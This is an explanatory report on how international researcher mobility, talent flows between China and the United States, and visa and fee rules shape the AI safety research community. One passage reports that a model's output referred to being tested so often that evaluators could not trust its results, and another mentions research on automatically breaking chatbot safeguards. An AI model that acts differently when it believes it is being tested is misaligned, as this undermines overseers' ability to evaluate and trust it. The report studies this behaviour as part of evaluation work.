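# How international researcher mobility shapes the AI safety research community

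## The AI safety research community and the ways researchers move between countries

AI safety researchers work to prevent serious harm from AI systems. Some study alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend. Others work on evaluation (measuring what a model can do and how it behaves), interpretability (explaining what happens inside a model), robustness (keeping a system reliable when conditions change or someone attacks it), or the governance of advanced models. The community is small, much of it is based in a few cities, and many members work outside the country where they grew up. Researcher mobility includes crossing borders to study, take a job, spend a few months on a fellowship, attend a conference or return home.

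### What counts as AI safety research, and who does it

Researchers have not agreed on which topics count as AI safety, according to *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) offers a workable classification of the technical research. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries drew it up around a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They sort the research mostly by when it comes into play. Risk assessment is the study of how likely and how severe a harm would be. Development covers the methods a team applies before it deploys a system, and control covers the tools for monitoring the system and intervening afterwards. Societal resilience, which the contributors gave its own heading in 2026 because misuse incidents had grown, concerns preparing society for failures that were not prevented. Policy research falls outside their scope,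 but headcounts of the field often include it, which can nearly double the number of "AI safety researchers".

AI safety researchers collaborate little with the neighbouring AI ethics community. *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a co-authorship study, found that over 80 percent of collaborations stay within one community or the other. A handful of authors link the two, and removing even a few of them from the data makes the separation much sharper. The study compares disciplines, not countries, but it gives some reason to think that a few well-placed people can matter a good deal in a field this small.

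The people on the Singapore contributor list work for companies (including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei), universities such as Tsinghua, Oxford and the National University of Singapore, non-profits such as the Center for AI Safety, and government bodies such as the Japanese and Korean AI safety institutes. Because they are conference participants, the list shows the range of employers but not each one's share of the field. Researchers' access to models depends on their employer. Company teams work directly on their own strongest models, while outsiders need the company's permission to test a model before release. Governments have tried to narrow that gap by hiring. The UK's AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates advanced models, reports over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

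### How many people work on AI safety

The most recent full headcount dates from 2025, and the field has grown since. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. (A full-time equivalent is one full-time job or the same amount of part-time work.) The same writer's 2022 estimates were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

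The writer listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and estimated the staff of each by checking its team page, LinkedIn and published work, then making what the post calls an "intuitive guess". Readers soon found that one organisation appeared twice, with 10 staff in one row and 40 in the other. One reader thought the figure of 30 for Google DeepMind was too low, and the count tends to omit people who spend only part of their time on safety. Another reader noticed that each new version of the analysis raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true total might be 50% higher than the estimate, or even double it.

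That inference is weaker than it looks because part of the upward revision came from a change of model. The new version assumes that each organisation has had its present number of staff every year since its founding, which gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010. But this assumption inflates the early years, so the post's growth rate of 21 percent a year for technical staff is probably too low.

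Company teams are the hardest to count. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) wrote in March that the people making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her tally as roughly 373 people among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Olson did not disclose a method, and a "safety" job can mean alignment research, content moderation or policy work, so the tally is more useful for arguing about proportions than for establishing an exact count.

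The evidence for 2026 is only indirect. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, includes an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows this year, more than three times the technical workforce in the 2025 count. Many of them will not stay in the field. Extending the 21 percent trend would put the technical workforce at about 730 by late 2026, but the real number is probably higher because there are so many trainees.

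### How researchers move and what they carry

A researcher who moves to another country may bring written results, tacit knowledge, norms and personal trust. Written results depend least on travel, since a paper posted online is available worldwide the same day. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down and that people mostly learn by working beside someone who has it. The idea goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, and scholars still disagree about how much of it anyone can put on paper. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) compares Polanyi's view that explicit knowledge always rests on tacit understanding with the view of the management theorists Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi that people can turn much tacit knowledge into explicit concepts and models. If Nonaka and Takeuchi are right about AI research, good manuals can replace much of the travel needed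 to share know-how.

In model evaluation, newcomers plausibly learn to spot a suspect result faster by working alongside colleagues than by reading reports. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that the output of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 referred to being tested so often that Apollo could not treat the results as reliable evidence of alignment. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that results can also depend heavily on how the tester sets up the system and draws out its abilities, and it calls for evaluators to document all of this. A report can record those settings, but the judgement that a particular result looks wrong is harder to pass on in writing.

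*Editorial Alignment* (2026), a study of professional editors, treats tacit knowledge as spread across a community of practice and tied to its setting. If the same is true of AI research, a researcher who moves alone takes only part of that knowledge, and a group that moves together takes much more.

What researchers can bring from one country to another depends on how long and how closely they worked with people there. Study abroad lasts longest and comes earliest, when students are still learning from a supervisor what good work looks like, so it can pass on tacit knowledge and norms as well as results. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* treats the family tree of mentors and students as a map of how tacit knowledge is passed down.

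Marta Granados Hernández, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), says the UK institute's recruitment from Google DeepMind and other leading companies helped build trust between the institute and the companies. The institute and Google DeepMind's headquarters are both in London, so part of this apparent effect of mobility may come from people changing employers without changing countries.

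Short stays include fellowships, which pair people early in their careers with mentors for a few months, and similar programs for established researchers. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a paid residency at Anthropic of six weeks to six months for experienced technical leaders. 80,000 Hours cites a survey by the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving, in which more than 60 percent of several hundred AI safety workers named a specific training or community-building project among the most important influences on their career path. The survey reached only people who had entered the field, so it cannot show how many would have done so anyway.

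Conferences last only days, which is too short to teach research skills but long enough to meet a paper's author. The AI Security Institute reports that government testing institutes from several countries also held talks alongside two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025 and ICML in Seoul in 2026.

The remaining kind of movement is return, in which researchers who have studied or worked abroad go home to work. Returnees can bring back what they gained abroad, including friendships with former colleagues, but what they can use depends on their new employer. Movement is also uneven across countries. The United States and China lead other countries in both training and attracting the best AI researchers, and their lead is growing, according to Damien Ma and Binyi Yang in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026).

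Ryan Kidd's career shows how these ties build up. Kidd did a doctorate in physics at the University of Queensland in Australia from 2017 to 2023, and for part of that time he organised a student group in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. In 2022 he became co-executive director of MATS, a fellowship based in Berkeley, California, that matches new AI safety researchers with mentors. The next year he co-founded the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared workplace for researchers, and since 2024 he has advised AI Safety ANZ, a group for Australia and New Zealand. He has therefore kept a link to his home region without a job there, and a dataset that records only where people studied and now work would miss it. His career is only an illustration, because most researchers do not run a fellowship, and a list of posts does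 not record which habits or ideas he took with him.

### Safety norms

A safety norm is a shared expectation among researchers about how to build or study AI safely, whether or not a law requires it. Researchers follow a norm because their colleagues do, and because they would have to explain themselves if they did not.

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release is the best-established example. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have agreed to give the UK institute access to their models before deployment. According to CEPA, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* calls evaluations of model capabilities "almost ubiquitous" but adds that their rigour varies greatly. Two laboratories can both follow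 the norm while one seriously tries to provoke harmful behaviour and the other runs a quick benchmark. Any study of whether the norm has spread between countries has to distinguish between these kinds of testing.

The second example is still forming. In September 2026 more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on every frontier AI company to embed independent evaluators. The signatories ask that no AI company own or govern the evaluators, that no payment depend on the findings, and that the evaluators keep full editorial control of what they publish. Some company leaders had already called for embedded evaluators, so the debate is now about the terms. Signatures are weak evidence of a norm, and it would be stronger evidence if companies accepted these conditions when the findings embarrassed them.

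### What "international safety cooperation" can mean

International collaboration on AI safety includes activities that require very different things of the people involved. Joint papers need only willing scientists. One example is the *2026 Singapore Consensus*, whose contributors come from American, European and Chinese institutions and state explicitly that it is a scientific consensus, not a policy document. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar mix of senior advisers, including Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing.

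Shared testing standards require institutions to measure the same thing in the same way. The main forum for this is a network of government institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its members have since renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes a joint exercise, led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom, to check how well models follow safety rules in different languages.

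At the 2023 Bletchley Park summit in England, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. It imposed no binding duties. A treaty limiting what a country's companies could build would be much harder to agree on.

China's case shows that success at writing papers together is weak evidence of progress on standards or treaties. Chinese researchers, including staff of a government-affiliated institute, helped write the Singapore document. China also signed the declaration at Bletchley and now has its own safety institute, but it is not a member of the testing network.

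### Three views of what movement does for safety

Supporters of open borders for researchers argue that movement spreads good practice and builds trust between scientists, which they may need in a crisis. Supporters of tighter controls argue that movement spreads dangerous know-how, because people who learn to test a powerful model often learn something about building one. Sceptics of both positions argue that movement matters less than who employs researchers, what they may publish and what their governments want.

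## Where AI researchers come from and where they work

The effect of researcher mobility on AI safety depends partly on how many researchers move, and in which direction. For AI as a whole, the best evidence is a series of studies that treat authors at one machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, as a sample of leading researchers. In the latest study, from September 2026, more of these researchers work in China than in the United States, although the United States still gains far more from abroad than it loses. None of the studies separates out AI safety researchers, so they describe only the wider field from which safety teams recruit.

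### How the talent trackers work

MacroPolo, a think tank of the Paulson Institute, launched its Global AI Talent Tracker in 2020 with a sample of 675 authors from NeurIPS 2019. *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the exercise for the 2022 conference. NeurIPS accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2022, and MacroPolo treated its authors as roughly the top 20 percent of AI researchers. When MacroPolo closed in 2025, Carnegie China, a centre of the Carnegie Endowment, took over the series, and Damien Ma and Binyi Yang produced the third edition from the 2025 conference.

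The trackers record where each author earned a first degree, went to graduate school and works now. They treat the country of the first degree as the researcher's origin, using it as a proxy for nationality. A country's retention rate is the share of researchers from that country who work there.

NeurIPS 2025 accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors. Ma and Yang traced the careers of 10,280 of these authors, or 40 percent, according to the Korean newspaper report *최상위 AI 인재들, 미국보다 중국 많이 선택…한국 4위* (헤럴드경제, 2026). The career histories came from OpenReview, where researchers submit papers to NeurIPS and fill in their own profiles. Stan (2026) reports in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that Ma and Yang processed the profiles with AI coding tools and had people check the results.

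The larger sample includes only the 10,280 authors whose undergraduate and graduate histories are both known, whereas MacroPolo's 2022 edition used a small random sample. If researchers in one country fill in their profiles more fully than researchers in another, the shares will shift even if nobody has moved. 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises The Economist's own count of the same conference, which found that 51 percent of the authors had started out in China, against Ma and Yang's 57 percent. Incomplete profiles may explain part of the gap, but both counts show a steep rise from 29 percent in 2019.

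### What changed between 2019 and 2025

All figures in the table are percentages. The 2022 and 2025 figures come from Ma and Yang, with some of the detail from 헤럴드경제. The 2019 figures come from Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), who went back to the original MacroPolo data in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29 | 46 | 57 |
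| Authors with a first degree from the US | 20 | 20 | 13 |
| Authors working in China | 11 | 27 | 41 |
| Authors working in the US | 59 | 46 | 34 |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in China | 37 | 57 | 69 |
| Chinese-origin authors who work in the US | 56 | 32 | 21 |

Estimates of the workplace shares in the 2022 column differ. Sheehan and Zhuang put them at 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China, while Ma and Yang's Carnegie China study puts them at 46 and 27 percent. Since 2022, the American share has fallen by 8 points on Sheehan and Zhuang's figures and by 12 on Ma and Yang's, and China overtakes the United States on both.

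Outside the two leaders, the numbers are small. Of the 10,280 authors, 706 work in continental Europe, 487 in South Korea, 312 in the United Kingdom and 271 in Singapore. South Korea retains 77 percent of its own researchers, second only to the United States at 89 percent, while Europe retains 60 percent. Even so, South Korea trained about 586 of the authors and employs 487, because few foreigners replace those who leave. Europe trained about 658 and employs 706, because it attracts more researchers from abroad than it loses.

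The ranking of institutions has also changed. In 2022 Google came first, and Microsoft and Meta were in the top ten. In 2025 Peking University and Tsinghua University came first and second, followed by KAIST, a South Korean science university. Google, now seventh, is the only company left in the top ten, and five of the ten are Chinese universities. The National University of Singapore and Nanyang Technological University have entered the top twenty, while ETH Zurich and Oxford have dropped out of the ranking.

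Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025), in *From Beijing to San Francisco*, avoided the sampling problem by counting the institutions on every accepted NeurIPS 2025 paper. They concluded that three hubs, Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco, increasingly shape frontier research.

### How the United States can lose share and still gain people

Ma and Yang report that the United States gained a net 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China lost a net 1,729. The exact counts in 헤럴드경제 show why these figures are consistent with the workplace shares, despite the apparent contradiction.

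Of the 10,280 authors in the sample, 5,903 (57.4 percent) took a first degree in China. Of those, 1,847 now work in other countries and 4,056 work in China. Another 118 authors took a first degree elsewhere and now work in China, which brings the total working there to 4,174 (40.6 percent of the sample). China's net loss is therefore 1,729 authors.

The United States, by contrast, gained more researchers than it lost. About 1,369 authors took a first degree there, 155 of them left, and 2,300 people arrived from other countries, which gives 3,514 working in the United States. That is more than twice as many as its own colleges produced.

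A country's net gain is the difference between its share of researchers by workplace and its share by first degree, so its share of the total can fall while that gap stays wide. The American gap narrowed from about 27 points in 2022 to about 21 in 2025. China's share by workplace was below its share by first degree, by about 19 points in 2022 and 17 in 2025.

The phrase "net gain in 2025" can also mislead. The figure counts everyone in the sample who now works in a different country from the one where they earned their first degree, whether they moved in 2025 or twenty years earlier. It therefore responds slowly to policy changes.

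Much of the rise in China's share involves no movement between countries. Chinese-origin researchers working in China made up 26 percent of the sample in 2022 and 39.5 percent in 2025. If the proportion of Chinese-origin researchers working in China had stayed at 57 percent while their share of all authors grew as it did, the 2025 figure would have been 32 or 33 percent. So about half of the 13-point rise reflects China producing a larger share of the conference's authors, and the other half reflects a higher proportion of them working in China.

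The conference also grew, from 2,671 accepted papers in 2022 to 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, the number working in the United States rose by about 60 percent, even though the country's share of authors fell, and the number working in China more than tripled.

Press accounts also often blur the difference between the share of researchers working in the United States who are of Chinese origin and the share of Chinese-origin researchers who choose the United States. *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS, has Ma noting that "the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States" rose after 2022. Ma and Yang claim that the first share rose by 4 points. The second fell from 32 to 21 percent.

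Even the 4-point rise depends on which 2022 figure is used as the baseline. The 2025 counts imply that about 1,250 of the 3,514 authors working in the United States, or 36 percent, took a first degree in China, slightly more than took one in the United States. Ma and Yang's figures imply about 32 percent for 2022, but the Paulson Institute's figure for that year, cited by KrASIA, was 38 percent, which would mean the share has fallen slightly. The evidence that over a third of the leading researchers in the United States have a Chinese first degree is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the proportion is growing.

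The study's most quoted number is the ratio of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to American-origin researchers in China, which fell from 46 to 1 in 2022 to 30 to 1 in 2025. The flow was very lopsided in both years, but the data cannot show whether it has become less so, because the 2022 ratio appears to rest on about ten Americans. Ma and Yang's 2022 sample contained 1,460 Chinese-origin researchers, some 464 of them in the United States, and 464 divided by 46 is ten. With five more Americans working in China in the sample, the 2022 ratio would have been 31 to 1. The 2025 ratio is steadier because it rests on about 42 people.

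### What became of Chinese researchers who went to the United States

Ma and Yang compare different people at different dates, so they cannot tell whether Chinese researchers already in the United States are leaving. MacroPolo's 2019 sample included 100 researchers who had a first degree from China and worked or studied at an American institution. When Sheehan and Zhuang looked them up again in 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had moved to other countries. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors, and 6 were still finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research.

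Sheehan told KrASIA that the result was "honestly quite surprising", because studies across many disciplines had found a sharp rise in Chinese scientists leaving the United States in those years. Historically, about 90 percent of Chinese students who came for a doctorate stayed long term, and 87 in a sample of 100 is not statistically distinguishable from that. The researchers who were in the United States in 2019 stayed at much the same rate as earlier ones. The big change was among later researchers, more of whom never left China.

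Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage project that tracks AI researchers by the year of their doctorate, partly supports this account. It reports that the number of researchers in each year's group grew 7.9 times between 2015 and 2023, and that 79 percent of those with a Chinese doctorate now work in China. It also estimates that researchers who return from abroad usually do so after seven to ten years, while Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up covers only six. If that estimate is right, some of the 87 may still return home, and it would be worth tracing the same 100 people again at the end of the decade.

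Research on the Chinese company DeepSeek seems to point the other way. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research publications, to study the people who wrote the company's first five papers. Of the 201 whose affiliations they could establish, 111 had only ever belonged to Chinese institutions, and 49 had at some point belonged to an American one. Most of the 49 went back to China. Nine had spent five years or more in the United States, and only three of those were still there.

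Johnston and Zegart's June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution covers seven papers and 356 authors. Among the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 percent) had spent their whole recorded careers at Chinese institutions, down slightly from 55.2 percent a year earlier. Of the authors who had moved between countries, 70.3 percent ended up in China. The 80 with any American affiliation were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each. They conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave, and that China now also produces frontier researchers who never pass through the United States.

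Sheehan and Zhuang find that 87 percent of Chinese researchers stayed in the United States, while Zegart and Johnston find that most went home. Both can be right because they sampled different groups. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in the United States and tracked who left, while Zegart and Johnston started with people who had written papers for the Chinese company DeepSeek and checked who had previously been in the United States. Anybody who stayed at Google or became a professor in California had little chance of entering the DeepSeek sample. If Sheehan and Zhuang had started from the staff lists of Chinese employers, they would have found the ten who left and none of the 87 who stayed, and the return rate would have looked like 100 percent.

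The people studied also differ. In the 2025 DeepSeek study, 31 of the 49 authors with American experience had spent just one year there. Many of those may have been visiting students who always meant to go home, and the United States did not lose them in the way it loses a new professor who resigns. The 87-of-100 follow-up is much better evidence of how many researchers the United States loses. The DeepSeek studies are better evidence of how much a leading Chinese company gains from training abroad. They suggest it gains a good deal, although more than half of its authors had no such training.

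The Hoover data also probably exaggerate the American connection. The 2025 study lists Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka among the DeepSeek authors' current American affiliations, and both are odd employers for language-model researchers. OpenAlex builds author profiles largely with software, which can merge two people who share a name, a frequent problem when Chinese names are written in Latin letters. Some of the recorded stays in America may therefore belong to other people, in which case more than 53.5 percent of DeepSeek's authors trained entirely in China.

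### Yang Zhilin and the weight of a single returnee

Yang Zhilin is one of the ten who left in Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up. He earned his bachelor's degree at Tsinghua in 2015, then did a doctorate in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was lead author on several widely cited papers. In 2023 he founded Moonshot AI in Beijing. The company has since raised more than a billion dollars. Its Kimi models are among the best whose weights anyone can download, and many American start-ups build on them.

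Sources disagree about when Yang went home. Sheehan and Zhuang write that he returned in 2023 to found Moonshot. Zijing Wu writes in The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) that he returned in 2019, right after finishing his doctorate in four years instead of the usual six. He had interned at Google and Meta, Apple wanted to hire him, and he could have had a postdoc at Stanford or MIT. His supervisor, Russ Salakhutdinov, recalled that Yang thought he would regret it for the rest of his life if he did not try starting a company. The account with the earlier date is more detailed, and 2023 may only be the year Moonshot began.

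Yang is one leaver in a hundred in a headcount, which gives him the same weight as a postdoctoral researcher who moved to a provincial university. The other returnees were also unusually prominent. One more founded a start-up, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. A low rate of return can therefore have a large effect. For safety, the positions returnees hold may matter more than their number, since the founder of a company that trains frontier models has a say in how it tests them, and few of the people who stayed abroad have that kind of influence in China.

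Yang's career also shows a gap in the Carnegie China figures. He took his first degree in China and works there now, so a tracker that compares those two facts counts him as retained, just like a colleague who never left. Because the 69 percent retention rate combines returnees with people who have no foreign experience, it cannot on its own show how much know-how or how many habits travel with researchers.

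### China's recruitment of foreign researchers

China keeps many more of its own researchers than it used to, but it attracts very few from elsewhere. The 118 incomers in the Carnegie China sample make up less than 3 percent of the people working in China, while incomers make up 65 percent in the United States.

The Chinese government has been trying to change this. Zeyi Yang's *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a new visa for scientists and lucrative research grants, introduced over the past two years while the Trump administration has made it harder for American companies to hire foreigners. Only the beginning of that effort can have affected a conference held in December 2025, so the 118 reflect China's appeal before the campaign more than its success.

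The same delay applies to the American figures. Experts cited by IANS warn that recent visa limits and research funding cuts may not show in the data yet, because many of the researchers in the sample decided years ago to study or work in the United States. The 2,300 arrivals therefore largely reflect earlier policy.

Ma and Yang give two likely reasons why more Chinese researchers stay in China: the country's AI industry has more jobs for them, and American visa rules have become stricter for Chinese graduate students. Ma described the shift as both a push and a pull, and cited the "formidable" industry built by companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot (The News International, *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers*, 2026). The tracker records only where researchers are, so its data can't show how much each reason contributed.

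### What the counts leave out

A first degree is an imperfect guide to where someone comes from. Fei-Fei Li, a pioneer of computer vision, grew up in Sichuan and took a first degree at Princeton, so trackers that assign origin by first degree would count Li as American talent that stayed in America. Kaiming He took a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate in Hong Kong, co-wrote one of the century's most cited papers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, and is now a professor at MIT who also works for Google DeepMind. The trackers would count He as talent that left China, though he did his best-known work there for an American employer. As more Chinese families send children abroad for a first degree, this method will undercount Chinese nationals.

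Drawing the sample from one conference, NeurIPS, affects the results. NeurIPS papers cover technical machine learning, and authors decide whether to submit. Leading American companies now publish less of their most advanced work, which may be part of the reason Microsoft and Meta fell out of the top ten. A researcher who joins OpenAI and stops publishing disappears from the sample, so the American share falls even though the researcher hasn't left the country. Chinese universities submit more papers every year, many of them written by doctoral students. Part of the rise in the share of authors with Chinese addresses therefore comes from a change in who publishes.

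凤凰网 reports that The Economist found that only 15 percent of the contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. It also mentions a leaked list according to which half of the first members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. Based on the conference sample, we would expect about a third in both cases. Neither figure comes from a careful survey, but a gap that wide is a reason not to apply the national averages to any one company.

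AI safety researchers are the hardest group to find in these data. Even if all of the roughly 600 technical researchers in the 2025 headcount had written a paper for NeurIPS 2025, they would have been little more than 2 percent of its authors, and all of them could change countries without shifting national shares by more than a percentage point or two. Many would not appear in the data anyway, because some work on policy and others publish mainly through company reports, government institutes or online forums.

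AI safety researchers are probably distributed differently from AI researchers as a whole. The United Kingdom employs 3 percent of the Carnegie China sample, fewer people than South Korea, yet London has both the AI Security Institute and Google DeepMind. Counting NeurIPS authors would give London little prominence and rank Peking University first in the world, without showing whether anyone there works on safety. Someone could identify the safety papers among the 5,823 and trace their authors through the same OpenReview profiles. Until then, the trackers can show how many AI researchers move between China and the United States, but not how many of them work on safety.

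## Visas, export controls and exit bans

The conference data mostly reflect choices that researchers made years ago under older rules. A Chinese graduate who wants to do safety research in California today needs a student visa, then a work visa, often a new visa stamp after a trip abroad, and finally a green card. Officials can refuse at each stage. Export-control law can also limit what a foreign employee may see inside a company, and China has tightened its control over who leaves. Most of these rules changed in 2025 or 2026, and American courts are still deciding whether some of them are lawful.

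### Student visas and the 2020 proclamation

On May 29, 2020, President Trump signed Proclamation 10043, *Suspension of Entry as Nonimmigrants of Certain Students and Researchers* (White House, 2020). He justified it by accusing Beijing of using some Chinese students, mostly postgraduates and postdoctoral researchers, to collect sensitive American technology.

The proclamation still applies. It suspends entry on F visas, for students, and J visas, for exchange visitors such as visiting scholars, for Chinese citizens with links to any entity that "implements or supports" China's "military-civil fusion strategy", Beijing's programme for coordinating civilian and military technology. Chodorow Law Offices' *Department of Defense Blacklist Will Lead to F and J Visa Denials* lists the links that count: funding from such an entity, past or present employment or study there, or research there or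 on its behalf. Undergraduates are exempt. The text that USC hosts also exempts people whose field would not contribute to the strategy and people whose entry would serve the national interest.

The proclamation does not name the entities, so applicants have had to guess. On June 10, 2026, the Pentagon published an updated list of 188 "Chinese military companies", which includes Alibaba and Baidu on the ground that both are affiliated with China's industry ministry. The list is meant to govern Pentagon purchasing, but Chodorow Law Offices, an immigration law firm, expects consular officers to use it as a guide to the proclamation as well. This is not published policy. Alibaba has sued to get off the list. The drone maker DJI lost a similar case and has appealed.

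If the prediction is right, a year at Alibaba could prevent a young researcher from taking up a doctorate or visiting post in the United States. The proclamation covers only F and J visas, so it would not stop the same person from entering on a work visa or attending a conference on a business visa. It therefore mainly affects long study and exchange visits, which are the moves most likely to pass on tacit knowledge and norms.

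Most foreign students in the United States may now stay until they finish their degree. In 2025 the administration proposed limiting students of every nationality to four years, after which they would have to apply for an extension. Most doctorates take longer than that. *Trump's Immigration Policies Overlook AI Talent* (Kraus, 2025) cites a survey of international students who planned to take a doctorate and stay in the country. Under such a rule, 18 percent would "definitely" not have chosen the United States, and another 31 percent "probably" would not have. Answers to hypothetical questions tend to exaggerate what people would do, but enrolment has in fact fallen. According to the Association of American Universities, federal data for 2025–26 show 17 percent fewer new international students and 12 percent fewer graduate students. The drop cannot be attributed to any one rule, because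 travel bans, funding cuts and the threatened deportation of thousands of students in early 2025 all came in the same period.

### How the H-1B and O-1 visas work

The H-1B is the usual visa for a foreign graduate whom an American employer wants to hire. The employer applies, the job must require specialised knowledge, and the worker must have at least a bachelor's degree. The visa lasts three years and can be extended for three more, as JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026) explains. Congress allows 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with American graduate degrees.

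Employers register hundreds of thousands of candidates for the 85,000 H-1B visas available under the annual cap, so the government holds a lottery. Everyone enters the first draw, and holders of American graduate degrees who lose get a second one. Universities and some non-profit and government research bodies are exempt from the cap and can hire at any time. A safety researcher can therefore skip the lottery with an offer from Berkeley but not with one from Anthropic.

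In 2025 the administration proposed giving H-1B candidates better odds if their pay is high for their occupation. Kraus points out that this favours seniority more than skill, since a well-paid event planner could outrank an AI engineer just out of university. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that the change would raise the median H-1B salary by only 3 percent.

The O-1 visa has no cap or lottery. It is for people of "extraordinary ability", and an applicant without a major international prize normally has to meet at least three of eight criteria, such as published research, original contributions of major significance, judging others' work or high pay. It lasts up to three years at first, and the holder can renew it. The O-1 suits established researchers. Someone who has just finished a three-month safety fellowship, with one paper and no citations, would struggle to qualify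 even if their work was promising.

Both visas involve two separate decisions. US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) approves the employer's petition. A consulate abroad then decides whether to issue the visa stamp, which lets the researcher travel to the US and ask to enter. Researchers can keep working legally in the US after the stamp expires, but once they leave they generally need a new one to return, and the consular officer can refuse it even if the petition is still valid.

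At the start of 2026, Zifan Wang, a research scientist at Meta, visited family and friends in China and applied for a new O-1 visa stamp to return to the United States, but the consulate refused. Wang had studied and worked in the United States for about seven years, has a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, and co-wrote a widely cited 2023 paper on automatically breaking chatbots' safeguards. In a post quoted by NDTV's *Unexpected And Crazy*, Wang announced a move from San Francisco to London and looked forward to meeting people there "working on AI and AI safety".

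Officials refused Wang at the visa stamp stage and gave no public reason. Headlines described this as a refusal of re-entry, but no border officer turned Wang back. The case shows that the visa for "extraordinary ability" does not protect its holder from a refusal during a family visit, though one case can't show whether consulates have become stricter with Chinese AI researchers. A colleague with the same visa might reasonably decide to stop travelling, and no migration dataset would record that decision.

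### The $100,000 fee on H-1B workers

The White House's *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (September 19, 2025) barred new H-1B workers from entering unless their employer paid $100,000. For a month the fee seemed to apply to every new petition, until USCIS limited it to workers outside the United States. A Chinese student finishing a doctorate at Stanford could switch to an H-1B without the fee, but a company bringing a safety researcher over from London would have to pay it. Bloomberg Law reported in February 2026 that few businesses had done so.

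Courts have disagreed about the fee, according to *Visa and immigration policy*, a guide from the American Institute of Physics that covers events up to late November 2026. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld the fee under the president's broad power to restrict entry. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts ruled that it was an unlawful tax. An appeals panel left that ruling in place in July, finding that the government was unlikely to win. Trump still extended the proclamation for another year on September 18, and on September 30 a judge in California issued a preliminary injunction. The government has suspended the fee while the cases continue.

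The California order blocked only the agencies' policies for collecting the money, not the proclamation itself, according to the Justice Action Center, which represents the plaintiffs. The agencies skipped the public notice and comment that the law requires, and they could try again by following that process.

In August the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes USCIS, had already proposed a fee of $103,265 on every petition subject to the annual cap, in *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026). A company hiring a foreign student straight from an American university would have to pay this fee, unlike the 2025 one. Universities and certain non-profit and government research organisations would not have to pay, according to Miller Mayer's *DHS Proposes New $103,265 Fee on Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2026).

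DHS's proposed fee rule rests on an unusual reading of the law, which allows immigration fees high enough to recover the full cost of processing applications. DHS argues that this cost includes work at other departments, such as Labor, Justice and State. The fee is not yet in effect, and AIP expects lawsuits if the rule becomes final.

For AI safety, the fee would matter most to small employers. A cost of $103,265 would be minor for a company that offers top researchers pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, but substantial for an evaluation non-profit with ten staff, unless it could show that it qualifies as an exempt research organisation. The rule could therefore push foreign safety researchers towards universities, which are exempt, and the largest companies, which can afford the fee.

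### Green cards from inside the country

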